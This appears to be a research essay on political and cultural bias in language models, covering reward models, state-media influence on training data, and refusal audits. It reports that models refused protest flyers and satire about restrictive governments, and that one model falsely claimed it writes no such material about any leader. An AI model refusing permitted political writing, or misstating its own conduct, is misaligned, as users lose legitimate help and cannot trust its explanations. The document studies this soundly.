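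Human preferences are another possible source. In preference tuning, developers often train a reward model to predict how much people would like an answer, then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested three publicly available reward models on 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements about the same topics. All three gave higher average scores to the left-wing statements. This could happen without anyone telling raters to prefer such statements, because raters may give higher scores to answers they agree with.

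This fits with work by Santurkar and colleagues, which Fulay and colleagues summarise as finding that base models were more right-leaning and moved left after fine-tuning. It fits less well with Olmo 3, whose base version leans left. The studies used different models and questions, so there may be no single stage at which all models acquire their lean.

Whether anyone intended a bias matters less once the developer knows about it. A company that measures a political lean in its model and releases the model unchanged has decided to accept that lean, even if it began as an accident of the training data.

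### Whether accuracy explains the skew

A skewed count of documents is not necessarily a bias, because the documents on one side may be more accurate. If 80 out of 100 documents about the climate say that human activity is warming it and 20 deny this, the majority is right, and a developer who changed the corpus to 50 of each would make the model less accurate.

This reply works for questions of fact, but most of the issues in Ceron and colleagues' study are also about goals. Facts can show what a childcare scheme would cost, but not whether the state ought to pay for it. In RefinedWeb, support for environmental protection has a stance score of 0.59, which accuracy might partly explain. Support for a "liberal society", which includes minority protections and gender equality, scores nearly as high at 0.52, although disagreements about it are much more about values. Ceron and colleagues did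 not compare the accuracy of left-leaning and right-leaning documents, so we cannot tell from their counts how much of the skew is justified.

Fulay and colleagues tested whether training a model to be truthful also moves it to the left. They took four datasets of scientific, everyday and other facts and removed the few examples with openly political content. They then used each dataset to train reward models, based on three sizes of Pythia, to prefer true statements to false ones. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the reward model gave higher scores to left-wing statements than to right-wing ones, and larger models usually leaned further left.

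One explanation is that the left-wing statements were more often true. Another is that pretraining text had already linked a careful, scientific style with left-wing politics, so rewarding that style also rewarded left-wing views. Fulay and colleagues looked for simpler clues, such as words like "not" appearing more often in both false and right-wing statements. Such clues could explain the left-wing lean only in the dataset of facts that language models had written. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, and it may have phrased one side's views more convincingly.

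The results for individual topics suggest that truth is not the whole explanation. The truth-trained models favoured the left most strongly on labour unions, and also on climate change and renewable energy, but they favoured the right on taxes and the death penalty. Science facts can't settle whether the state should execute murderers, so a model that had learned only to recognise truth should have favoured neither side. Training a chatbot purely for accuracy might therefore still make it lean left on some issues and right on others. It is uncertain how much of this bias would reach the chatbot's answers, because Fulay and colleagues tested only the reward models and did not use them to train a chatbot.

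## How state-controlled media shifts what models say about governments

A government can influence a language model without any authority over the company that trains it, by changing the text the model learns from. It can publish a lot of text that favours it and censor text that criticises it. Suppose the web has 50 favourable and 50 critical articles about a government. If the government publishes 50 more favourable articles, the favourable share rises from 50% to 67% (100 ÷ 150). If it instead removes 40 of the critical ones, the share rises to 83% (50 ÷ 60). Doing both raises it to 91% (100 ÷ 110).

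*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) is the most detailed research on this kind of influence. Five of its six studies are about China, and the sixth compares 37 countries. The China studies focus on state-coordinated media, news text that a government has scripted or selected, whoever publishes it. The researchers used 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier work had traced to scripts from China's central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas. Both commercial and party newspapers printed the scripted articles, so a reader might not know that the state had written them.

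### State-coordinated text in training data

The first study looked for this material in CulturaX, a public collection of web text derived from Common Crawl. Waight and colleagues compared documents by the five-word sequences they contain. If no sequence repeats within a document, the measure is:

similarity = shared sequences ÷ √(sequences in the first document × sequences in the second)

The researchers counted two pages as a match if their similarity was at least 0.2, which is the score for two pages with 200 sequences each that share 40. Two assistants read pairs just above this cutoff and judged that 86% and 95% of them, respectively, involved one page copying from the other or both copying from a common source.

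About 3.1 million (1.64%) of the nearly 190 million Chinese documents in CulturaX matched text from state-controlled media. The rate was between 3% and 24% for documents that named political leaders or institutions, while the rate for documents about football or the weather was close to the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of the copied text.

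The paper points out that 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia, but this compares copies of state-coordinated media found anywhere on the web with the pages of a single site. In a fairer comparison, the researchers also searched for copied Wikipedia text and found that state-coordinated media matched 12 times as many documents. A match doesn't show that a page supports the government, because a foreign newspaper may quote an official statement to criticise it.

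The second study tested whether commercial models, whose training text is secret, could complete distinctive phrases from memory. The researchers chose about 1,000 phrases of 20 words typical of state-coordinated media and about 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words and checked how closely its continuation matched the real ending. The GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, and completed the other phrases at the same or a lower rate.

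Official language is often formulaic, so a model might complete a phrase correctly without having been trained on it. The researchers checked this by counting the different endings that followed each opening in a sample of CulturaX. Only one ending appeared for 44% of the openings from general web text, compared with 6% of the state-coordinated ones. The state-coordinated phrases were therefore harder to predict, so they were likely in the models' training data. The test can't measure what share of that data they made up.

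*Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, repeats the test with ten newer models and reports that newer and larger models complete more of the phrases. Some of the increase may come from a change in method, because only the newer models were instructed to continue the text without comment.

### Training a model on scripted news

Finding state-coordinated text in the training data doesn't show that it changes a model's answers. To test this, the third study continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese text. The researchers trained three copies, each on a different set of Chinese documents:

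| Added text | Source | Matched to the scripted news by |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted news | Newspaper articles based on government scripts | – |
| Unscripted news | Other articles from the same group of state-controlled newspapers | Broad topic, year and length |
| General web text | CulturaX documents with little or no overlap with state-coordinated media | Length |

The researchers saved a version of each copy after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. They then tuned every saved version to answer questions, using the same 6,706 mostly English instructions, and did the same with the original Llama 2 as a baseline.

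Next, they asked every version 144 questions about China in Chinese, such as whether its courts are fair. GPT-4o compared each answer with the baseline's answer to the same question and chose the one more favourable to China. The result is a win rate:

win rate = comparisons in which the retrained model's answer was more favourable ÷ all comparisons

A win rate of 50% would mean that the extra training had not made the answers more or less favourable overall. All three sets of text made the answers more favourable, and scripted news had the largest effect. After 6,400 examples of scripted news, the win rate was almost 80%. Each example had at most 512 tokens, so the model had trained on no more than about 3.3 million tokens of scripted news, which is tiny compared with the amount of text used in pretraining.

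The paper gives the answers of the fully retrained models to two of the questions:

| Model | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 | Yes, the central government holds the power | To a certain extent |
| With general web text | Yes, under the Communist Party | Yes, and China has a multi-party system |
| With unscripted news | No, its system is a hybrid | Yes, but the government may influence the results |
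| With scripted news | No, its socialist system is a form of democracy | Yes, and the government punishes misconduct |

The answers to the first question illustrate the average result. On the second, the model trained on unscripted news was the most critical of the four, so the type of training text affects the overall balance of answers but does not determine each one.

### What the three sets of text can separate

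With scripted news alone, the experiment could not have ruled out that any Chinese text would have the same effect. People who write in Chinese may simply think better of China's government than people who write in English. The other two sets of text make it possible to compare the effects step by step:

| Comparison | Main difference | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and general web text | More Chinese text | Fluency in Chinese, and the effects of censorship on the web |
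| General web text and unscripted news | News from state-controlled newspapers | Topic and style |
| Unscripted and scripted news | Government scripts | Narrower topics, and how often phrases recur |

The last comparison is the most informative because both sets contain Chinese news from the same newspapers and years. Something about the scripted articles themselves must contribute to their larger effect, since neither the language nor the general style of Chinese journalism can easily explain it.

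The opinions in the scripted articles may not be the only reason for their effect on the model. The topic categories are as broad as "local politics", so a scripted article about a party congress could be paired with an unscripted one about a city's new bus routes. Scripted articles also repeat the same wording, and repetition helps a model learn. A thousand differently worded articles with the same opinions might have had a weaker effect.

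State influence also reaches the general web text. Removing documents that copy state-coordinated media leaves those that paraphrase it, and no filter can restore criticism that censors have deleted. Some of the effect of general web text may therefore come from the government, in which case the difference between scripted news and web text understates the government's total influence. The experiment also can't separate this indirect influence from the sincere views of people who write in Chinese, which matters for whether the change counts as cultural or ideological bias.

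A fourth set of text, such as news about Chinese politics from independent newspapers in Taiwan, could help separate the effect of political content from the effect of language. The content would matter more if this text made the model more critical of China's government, while language would be a better explanation if the answers became more favourable instead.

The win rate measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much, so many slight changes could produce a rate of 80%. For this reason, the researchers also had GPT-4o rate whether each answer, on its own, was positive about China, and scripted news again had the largest effect. With 144 questions, the margin of error for a rate of 80% is about 7 percentage points. That margin accounts only for the choice of questions, and chance differences between training runs could add to it. But the experiment gave similar results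 with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

Waight and colleagues describe the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism, because it differs from commercial training in several ways. They trained the model on the state-coordinated text last, and models tend to retain recent text best. They also trained only a small set of added parameters. The effect shrank when they translated the tuning instructions into Chinese. Commercial models get much more tuning, some of it presumably in Chinese, so the same text could have a considerably weaker effect on them.

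### The same question in Chinese and English

The extra training changed answers most in Chinese. It also had a fairly large effect in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, and a smaller one in English. If state-coordinated text also affects commercial models, they should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

In the fourth study, GPT-3.5 answered the same questions in both languages, including whether Xi Jinping is a good leader. The researchers translated the answers so that each pair was in one language. Nine assistants then chose the more favourable answer in each pair without knowing which prompt it came from. They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for questions about other countries.

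The second figure is an average, and results differed between countries. A larger test used 828 questions about six countries, with models judging the answers. When prompted in Chinese, several models gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea, but answers about the United States and the United Kingdom were not consistently more favourable. This pattern fits the influence of Chinese state media, which tend to defend friendly governments, and is hard to explain if models are just more polite in Chinese. Another possible explanation is that Chinese internet users have warmer views of Russia than English-speaking users do.

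For questions about China, the answer to the Chinese prompt won 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The figures were 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. In these two pairs, the more capable model had the larger gap, so greater capability does not automatically solve the problem.

The fifth study used real user questions, including 822 messages to ChatGPT that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party, and found the same pattern. From a hand-checked sample, the researchers estimated that only 1.7% of Chinese-language conversations in their source were about Chinese politics. In about half of those, the user asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, and in 30% the user wanted information or an opinion.

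### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. It covered 37 countries, such as Vietnam and Poland, where at least 70% of the speakers of the country's main language live. In such countries, a government that controls the media can influence much of the text in that language. Four models answered about 134 questions per country in both English and the country's main language. The researchers then compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

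The less free a country's press, the more favourably the models described its government in the local language compared with English. For the countries with the freest press, answers in the local language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly less so. The pattern was weaker for questions about individual leaders, where the Claude models' answers were about equally favourable in both languages.

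This is a correlation, and press freedom is not the only difference between these countries. The six with the freest press are all Nordic or Baltic, while the six with the least free press include Turkmenistan, Tajikistan and Pakistan, which are poorer and have less text online. A model that writes poorly in Turkmen might give blander and therefore more positive answers. But then it should also be more positive about the United States in Turkmen, and the researchers found no such pattern. The correlation was much the same with Spanish instead of English, and with other measures of press freedom.

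These checks make the models' language skills an unlikely explanation. But people in countries with a less free press may still write more favourably about their governments without following a script, whether from conviction or fear. Fear of punishment would still be state influence, but a search for scripted text could not detect it.

An additional study of childhood vaccination suggests that official text can affect models' answers even when it isn't meant to persuade. For 59 countries, the researchers asked three models in each country's language when a child should have particular vaccines. The models usually gave the American schedule, even in at least half of the cases where the country's own schedule differed. They gave the local schedule more often when most speakers of the language lived in that country. A health ministry's published schedule can therefore partly offset the models'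 American default.

### Newer models and objections

The original audits used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Claude 3 models. *Model Audit*, also on the project's website, repeats the comparison between Chinese and English with nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* reports that the link with press freedom persists in newer models.

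Unlike the original studies, the repeats leave out questions that a model refused to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions in the comparison between Chinese and English, and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% in the test of 37 countries. If models refuse the most sensitive questions most often, the results mostly reflect the milder ones.

DeepSeek V4 Pro also shows that a small gap between languages doesn't mean a small bias. Its Chinese answer won only 59% of comparisons because its English answers already praised China's political system. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares models with each other in the same language and gives each one a score:

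chance that A's answer is more favourable than B's = A's score ÷ (A's score + B's score)

V4 Pro has about 40 times the odds of the average model, so it would win about 98% of comparisons with one (40 ÷ 41). A Chinese company may have tuned its model to follow the government's position, and these comparisons can't separate the effect of that tuning from the effect of training text. The evidence for the indirect route therefore depends on models from American companies, which have no obvious reason to favour China's government only in Chinese.

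Waight and colleagues acknowledge two main limits. They could identify only some of the state-influenced text, and they can't compare a commercial model with an identical one trained without that text. They argue that state control of the media best explains all six results together, though each result has other possible explanations. It is reasonable to conclude that the influence exists, but its size in commercial models is still unknown because only the Llama experiments changed the training text.

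Little criticism of the paper has been published so far. The blog flyingpenguin objects that the paper's criteria apply equally to American national myths in English-language sources, such as flattering accounts of George Washington. This is a fair point about the baseline, because a gap between Chinese and English answers doesn't show which is closer to the truth, and some of it could come from English text that is unusually hostile to China. The objection is weaker against the Llama experiment, which compares Chinese texts with each other. A government that sends scripts to newspapers also controls the text more directly than one whose citizens repeat patriotic stories.

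None of the six studies measured whether the chatbots' answers changed anyone's opinion, and the researchers think that the influence so far has been unintentional. They do worry that a chatbot can make official rhetoric look like neutral information by hiding its source. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, goes further than the evidence by suggesting that authoritarian governments are benefiting from their investment in state-run media.

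State media can also reach users through a chatbot's web searches. The American think tank FDD (2026) argues that chatbots often link to state media because it is free to read, while many Western newspapers charge readers or block AI companies' crawlers. This influence doesn't depend on pretraining, so removing state-coordinated text from the corpus would not stop it.

### Refusals to criticise leaders

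Fortune (2026) presents the *Nature* research and a test of ten commercial models as two forms of the same problem. The test comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), which examines whether models refuse to criticise some governments more often than others. The Board is a group of experts that rules on what Meta must allow on its platforms, and Meta funds it through an independent trust.

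In March 2026, the Board asked the models in English for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively punish criticism of the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States do not. The models refused 34% of the requests about the first group and 14% of those about the second. The average hides large differences between models, as these eight show:

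| Model | Refusals about freer places | Refusals about restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

AP (2026) reported that, in five attempts each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles, and never against Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand or the Saudi crown prince. It sometimes said it does not write such material about any political leader, which the flyers against Trump and Charles contradict.

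The models were not generally more sympathetic to restrictive governments. The Board also asked them for yes-or-no opinions, and they refused 41% of these questions for both groups of governments. Across all the models, the answers they gave were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments, mainly because of Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4 Fast. The answers were also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive governments, but 57% of those answers mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% of the equivalent answers about freer governments.

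DeepSeek's models were an exception on China. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3.2's opinions about Chinese leaders and institutions were favourable, as were 84% of DeepSeek-R1's. But only 2% of DeepSeek-R1's opinions about Turkish leaders and institutions were favourable, so it doesn't support restrictive governments in general.

### Training data, local law or refusal training

Training on state-controlled media doesn't easily explain the refusals. Such training should make answers more favourable to restrictive governments, but Llama 4 Maverick, which refused 30% of requests about restrictive places, never recommended supporting the authorities there when it gave an opinion. The requests were also in English, where text from the Thai or Saudi government is probably a small part of the corpus. Ordinary journalism is a more likely influence. A model trained on many reports of Thais going to prison for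 insulting their king may associate such criticism with crime and danger, even if every report condemned the law.

Caution about local law could also explain many refusals. Almost all of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia mentioned laws against insulting the monarch. But a model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of what caused its answer, as the Oversight Board warns. The refusals also don't follow the law closely. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer the Board requested against Turkey's president, although Turkey was one of the restrictive countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, where such criticism is legal, compared with 7.5% for the other four freer places. It may have treated Taiwan as sensitive because of the dispute with China.

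The Board sent its requests from Australia, and Board member Suzor concludes in *An Export We Don't Want* that models are spreading repressive countries' speech restrictions to everyone. In Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, co-chair Paolo Carozza calls this "extended censorship by proxy". The wording of the requests weakens this argument, because the flyer prompt placed the protest in the country concerned and did not state that the user was in Australia. A model could reasonably infer that someone would hand out the flyer in Bangkok and risk prison. Refusing for that reason isn't the same as applying Thai law to a protest in Brisbane, though it may still be wrong because protesters can judge the danger for themselves.

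The limericks are a better test because their prompt did not mention a protest. Most models refused them less often than the flyers, which suggests that some of the gap comes from concern about protests rather than deference to the rulers.

The differences between models suggest that the cause is refusal training, the part of post-training that teaches a model which requests to decline. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash come from the same company and probably learned from similar text, but only Pro refused requests about restrictive countries. Grok 4 Fast had no gap either, and xAI says it aims to give users as much control as possible.

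Training data and refusal training probably produce the gap together. Pretraining can teach a model which countries are dangerous for critics, and post-training can teach it to decline requests that seem dangerous. A model that never refuses such requests will show no gap, whatever it has learned about Thailand. The Board favours a similar explanation but says that its test can't establish the cause. The size of the gap is also uncertain because the test covered only ten places.

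Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one detail of the request at a time. They could ask for a flyer against the Thai king for a protest in Brisbane, then for one in Bangkok, and say where the user lives in each case. If the model refused only the Bangkok request, local law or safety would be the best explanation. If it refused both, it would be avoiding criticism of the king himself. Anyone can download the Meta and DeepSeek models that the Board tested, so researchers could also train copies to refuse fewer harmless requests and see whether the gap between countries closes.

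## Whether cultural and ideological bias can be told apart

If a language model refuses to write a limerick about Thailand's king, the refusal may reflect a Thai custom or a bias toward the Thai government, and its wording doesn't show which. Some researchers would treat this case as an exception to a clear distinction between cultural and ideological bias, while others doubt that the distinction is clear.

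### Gaps, sides and defaults

If cultural and ideological bias differ in kind, a model defaults to one culture because its training data covers others poorly. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) describes a model trained mainly on English-language Western media that fills gaps in its data with more common patterns. Such a model could leave out Nigerian weddings without anyone having opposed them. An ideologically biased model, on this view, has seen both sides of a dispute and favours one.

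In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) provide the best evidence for this view. They asked seven models questions on 60 subjects, such as unemployment insurance, in English and Chinese without naming a country. When they told the models to give a single answer, 74.5% of the English answers assumed American rules and 53.3% of the Chinese answers assumed China's. Without that instruction, the models often answered the English questions in general terms or compared countries. An answer that assumes American rules is useless to a German but isn't partisan, and the German can probably fix it by mentioning Germany.

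Even here, cultural and ideological bias can't be cleanly separated, because the 60 subjects included legal protections for freedom of expression and religion. Giving someone China's rules on free speech instead of America's is a more political mistake than giving them the wrong tax form.

Leaving things out is also a common way of taking sides. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) notes that journalism researchers list omission as a standard form of media bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) likewise counts an answer as biased if it omits a legitimate viewpoint, unless the user asked for only one side.

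Other researchers argue that choosing whose life counts as normal is itself political. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, object that bias is always relative to some standard, which people rarely state. In their example of websites that require real names, researchers could measure whose names a site wrongly rejects, but that would not settle what a real name is, who decides, or whether the site needs the rule. They would rather ask what position a model's outputs reflect, since they think outputs always reflect one.

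Dunivin, Han and Bollenbacher (2026), in *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation*, agree that "there is no neutral default". Japan, Iran and Italy have different norms for how directly a business email should make a counteroffer, so a model that writes such an email has to follow somebody's norms. A model that ignores culture still follows some norms but leaves the choice unstated.

Every wedding description comes from some culture, but that doesn't make every default political in the same way. If "political" covers both mentioning bridesmaids at a wedding and a ban on criticising the ruling party, the word no longer helps anyone decide which problem is worse or how to fix it.

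The argument is stronger where a cultural gap has political effects. According to *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (2026), some political cultures value adversarial argument, while others rely more on personal testimony or communal authority. A model trained on only one of these traditions may treat the others as weak reasoning, even if it favors neither side of the issue.

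A third position is that the two biases overlap but can be measured separately. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) asked models about facts and about political disputes. According to the summary in *We're Cooked!* by Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026), the models adapted to the language of the question on factual questions, but their answers on disputes again showed the influence of their training culture. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found most models broadly neutral when they summarised political news but describes most as poorly equipped for cultural nuance, a difference that a single score for both biases would hide.

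An experiment by Gorovaia and colleagues shows that cultural and ideological bias cannot always be measured separately. They asked eight models to translate a recipe into the language of "the enemy", "the aggressor", "the coloniser" or "the neighbour", without saying which language they meant. Every model linked Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian and Azerbaijani to Russian, and Hebrew to Arabic, which suggests an association with conflicts. But every model also linked Portuguese to Spanish and Thai to Lao, which may reflect only geography. When a model answered in English, the researchers could not tell whether the choice was political or simply due to the larger amount of English in its training data.

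*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) suggests a more useful boundary, between cultural knowledge and values. It treats cultural and political defaults as the same failure to represent people's variety, but discusses cultural knowledge separately and groups cultural values with politics. Under this division, what guests eat at a Nigerian wedding is a matter of knowledge, while whether a couple should need their parents' consent is a matter of values, on which people may disagree politically.

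### An example with invented figures

Suppose researchers test one model on weddings and on a proposed tax increase. They ask it for 100 wedding descriptions without naming a country, then for 100 set in Nigeria. Graders also score out of 10 the quality of the descriptions and of the model's essays on the tax increase. All the figures are invented.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| American weddings when the question names no country | 70 of 100 |
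| American weddings when the question names Nigeria | 2 of 100 |
| Quality of descriptions of American weddings | 8 |
| Quality of descriptions of Nigerian weddings | 5 |
| Quality of essays for the tax increase | 8 |
| Quality of essays against the tax increase | 5 |

The 70 looks like a default, and the essay scores look like slant. But the descriptions of weddings have the same scores as the essays, even though Americans and Nigerians aren't arguing over whose weddings are right. Five tests could help tell a default from slant.

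### Whether anyone intended it

The United States government uses intention to define ideological bias in the models it buys. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum to federal agencies, repeats the rule that developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. *Hidden Algorithms of Culture*, by contrast, defines cultural bias as a preference that is "often unintentional".

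The test of whether a bias was intended works for Grok in July 2025, when xAI instructed it in writing to be politically incorrect. The test fails for the three reward models that Fulay and colleagues found to favour left-wing statements, because raters' preferences could have produced that lean without anyone planning it. A cultural default can also be intentional, as when a company has its assistant assume American law.

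Outsiders can rarely check whether a bias was intended. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, point out that nobody can fully know what a decision-maker intended. Vought suggests that agencies ask sellers for system prompts, which could reveal an instruction, and for the results of tests with pairs of political prompts, which would detect a lean whether or not anyone had planned it. None of the six figures in the invented example is evidence of intention.

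### Whether naming the culture removes it

If a default only fills in missing context, it should disappear once the user supplies that context. In the example, the number of American weddings falls from 70 to 2. In a real case, GPT-4o's answer about pumpkins changed from orange to green when the question mentioned Japan. Adding context can't correct the tax essays in the same way, because the request already names the side.

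The test fails when a model is told which culture the user means but still doesn't adapt. *CCBENCH* (2026) tested models on health questions in conversations where users hinted at their cultural norms. The models rarely worked non-Western norms into their advice, even when the researchers spelled out the norm. They were better at not stereotyping users who rejected a tradition, but apparently only because their usual answers contained few cultural details. This cultural bias persists when the culture is named, as do the lower scores for Nigerian weddings.

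A cultural cue, such as the language of the prompt, can also change a model's political lean. Walker and Timoneda (2025) found that GPT models gave more conservative answers in the languages of more conservative societies. So a bias that changes with the culture suggested by the prompt may still be ideological.

The test also depends on a clear default, which some subjects lack. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compared models' answers about several concepts with and without a named country. Their default answers about time were closer to their American answers than to their Indian or Brazilian ones. Their default answers about success were closer to their Japanese answers than to their American ones, and those about family were not clearly closer to any country's.

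### Whether swapping the sides changes the answer

A swap test keeps the request the same and exchanges the two sides. Bladon and Bent did this in their stories about disputes between countries. They also asked both which country acted more justifiably and which acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should pick China for the first question and its opponent for the second. Only 31 of the 79 stories produced this reversal in at least 70% of combinations of model and language, so the answers to the rest may have been reactions to wording. The main results use only those 31.

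The results include a good example of partisan bias. Alibaba's tuned Qwen 2.5 favoured China over the United States at odds of about 77 to 1, but over Indonesia at only about 2 to 1. If the model had favoured China only because its training data contained more text about China, the preference should have been stronger against Indonesia, since there is probably far less text about Indonesia than about the United States.

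*Poli-Bias* (2026) applies the swap to written analyses of conflicts and compares their framing, severity, arguments, use of norms and attribution of blame. For some models, much of the difference came from refusing the task, or rejecting its premise, for only one of the two countries. Refusals make quality hard to compare. If a model is asked for ten essays on each side, writes all ten for one but only six for the other, and scores 8 on every essay it writes, the averages are 8 and 8 when refusals are left out, but 8 and 4.8 when they count as zero.

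The test does not separate the two kinds of bias when the model is less familiar with one side. Tiny Aya Global did far better on everyday questions about the United States than on those about northern Nigeria, though it has no ideological bias against Nigeria. The graders may also distort the results. If they reward adversarial argument, they may give only a 5 to a good essay that relies on testimony.

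A follow-up could test whether a model scores low because it lacks knowledge or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. Researchers could give the model notes on Nigerian weddings and a list of the best arguments against the tax, then ask again. If a score rose from 5 to 8, the model had probably lacked the material, but if it stayed at 5, there was another cause. *CCBENCH* did something similar by spelling out cultural norms, and its result suggests that some cultural bias isn't caused only by missing knowledge.

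### Whether balancing the data removes it

A gap in coverage should close when a developer adds the missing text. This happened in the experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues, where small models predicted a continent's news better if their training text included news from that continent.

But ideological bias can respond to data too. When Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on scripted Chinese news, its answers became more favourable to China's government, so a bias that changes with the training text is not necessarily just cultural. Balancing the pretraining data can also fail, because a bias can enter later. Qwen 2.5's preference for China appeared only after post-training, although Bladon and Bent describe its base version as pretrained mainly on Chinese text, so a better-balanced pretraining corpus would probably have made little difference.

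This test is therefore better at showing where a bias came from than what kind it is. It also needs a definition of balance. For weddings, balance might mean amounts of text in proportion to each country's population. For the tax, it might mean equal amounts of text from each side, or amounts in proportion to each side's support.

### When an answer is both Western and progressive

Cultural and ideological bias overlap most in the surveys that researchers use to measure culture. The cultural map's ten questions include abortion, homosexuality and signing petitions, and *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025) calls the last one signing "a political petition". Environmental protection, gender equality and tolerance of foreigners, gays and lesbians are causes of the left in the United States, and *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (2023) lists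 them among the map's self-expression values.

The full World Values Survey also mixes cultural and political questions. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) counts 61 of its 248 non-demographic items as being about political participation or political systems. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) includes immigration's effect on crime and the choice between freedom and equality among its value topics. Kazemi and colleagues chose the survey partly because it covers "political and ethical values", although they used it to study culture.

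Tests of political bias also include cultural content. OpenAI took its topics from American party platforms and from "culturally salient" issues such as parenting and gender roles. One of its neutral questions is "Are young moms happy?" The company began with American English and says early results suggest that the same forms of bias appear in other regions. Still, American party platforms influenced which subjects counted as political.

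One answer can support two readings. In an invented example, people rate how justifiable abortion is from 1 to 10. The average is 3 worldwide, 5 in the United States and 8 in Sweden, and a model answers 8.

| Comparison country | Part of the gap that matches the country's culture | Part left over |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 − 3 = 2 | 8 − 5 = 3 |
| Sweden | 8 − 3 = 5 | 8 − 8 = 0 |

The same answer from a model can look progressive when compared with Americans' answers and simply Swedish when compared with Swedes'. Neither that answer nor more questions on which Swedes and American progressives agree can settle which description is right. The models' shared lean towards self-expression, the best-supported finding about the cultural map, could therefore be Western, progressive or both.

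*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes cultural and ideological bias together, reporting that models favour the views of WEIRD populations (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and of liberal, educated and wealthy people. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* helps separate some of these traits, because Japan, Taiwan and Hong Kong score highly on the WEIRD measures without being Western. A model that resembles Japan as closely as it resembles Germany may reflect wealth and education more than Western culture.

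Questions on which cultural and ideological bias predict different answers would help more. Americans tend to care more about God and express more national pride than Western Europeans do, so a typically American model should answer differently from a progressive one on both. Researchers can also ask questions with no partisan content, such as what the emergency number is in Spain. A model that answers 911 is showing an American default. Differences between countries can't easily explain why a model would write a better essay for one side of an American tax dispute, so that result would show a partisan lean.

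There is therefore a good case for measuring cultural and ideological bias separately on factual questions and on disputes within one country. The case is much weaker for moral questions that divide both countries and parties, because a single answer can be evidence of either bias.

### Which standard counts as unbiased

The last test sorts biases by the standard they violate. *Ethology of Latent Spaces* (2026) distinguishes statistical bias, which is much the same as statistical skew, from normative bias, a departure from an ethical or political norm. In the invented example, the 70 American weddings are a statistical bias because they depart from Americans' share of the world's population, while the essay scores are a normative bias because they depart from a norm of equal treatment.

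The test for telling cultural bias from ideological bias fails for a wedding with two grooms. Most people live in countries that don't allow such weddings, so a model that represented the world's population proportionally would seldom describe one. A norm of equal treatment might require many more such descriptions. Whether the model is biased at all depends on which standard is used, and choosing between them means taking a side.

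Researchers often leave the standard unstated. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite a review of 189 papers on bias in AI, 82% of which gave no working definition of bias. Even an explicit standard can be impossible to meet. According to *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026), Qadri and colleagues treated countries that appeared in under 10% of travel recommendations as minimally represented. If each answer recommends cities in five countries, at most 50 countries can reach 10% (5 ÷ 0.1), so most countries must fall below that threshold.

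Four standards are common, and they give different verdicts on the weddings and the essays:

| Standard | 100 weddings with no country named | Essays for and against the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to population | About 4 American and 18 Indian | More attention to the more popular side |
| Equal between sides | Each country about once in 200 descriptions | The same quality for both |
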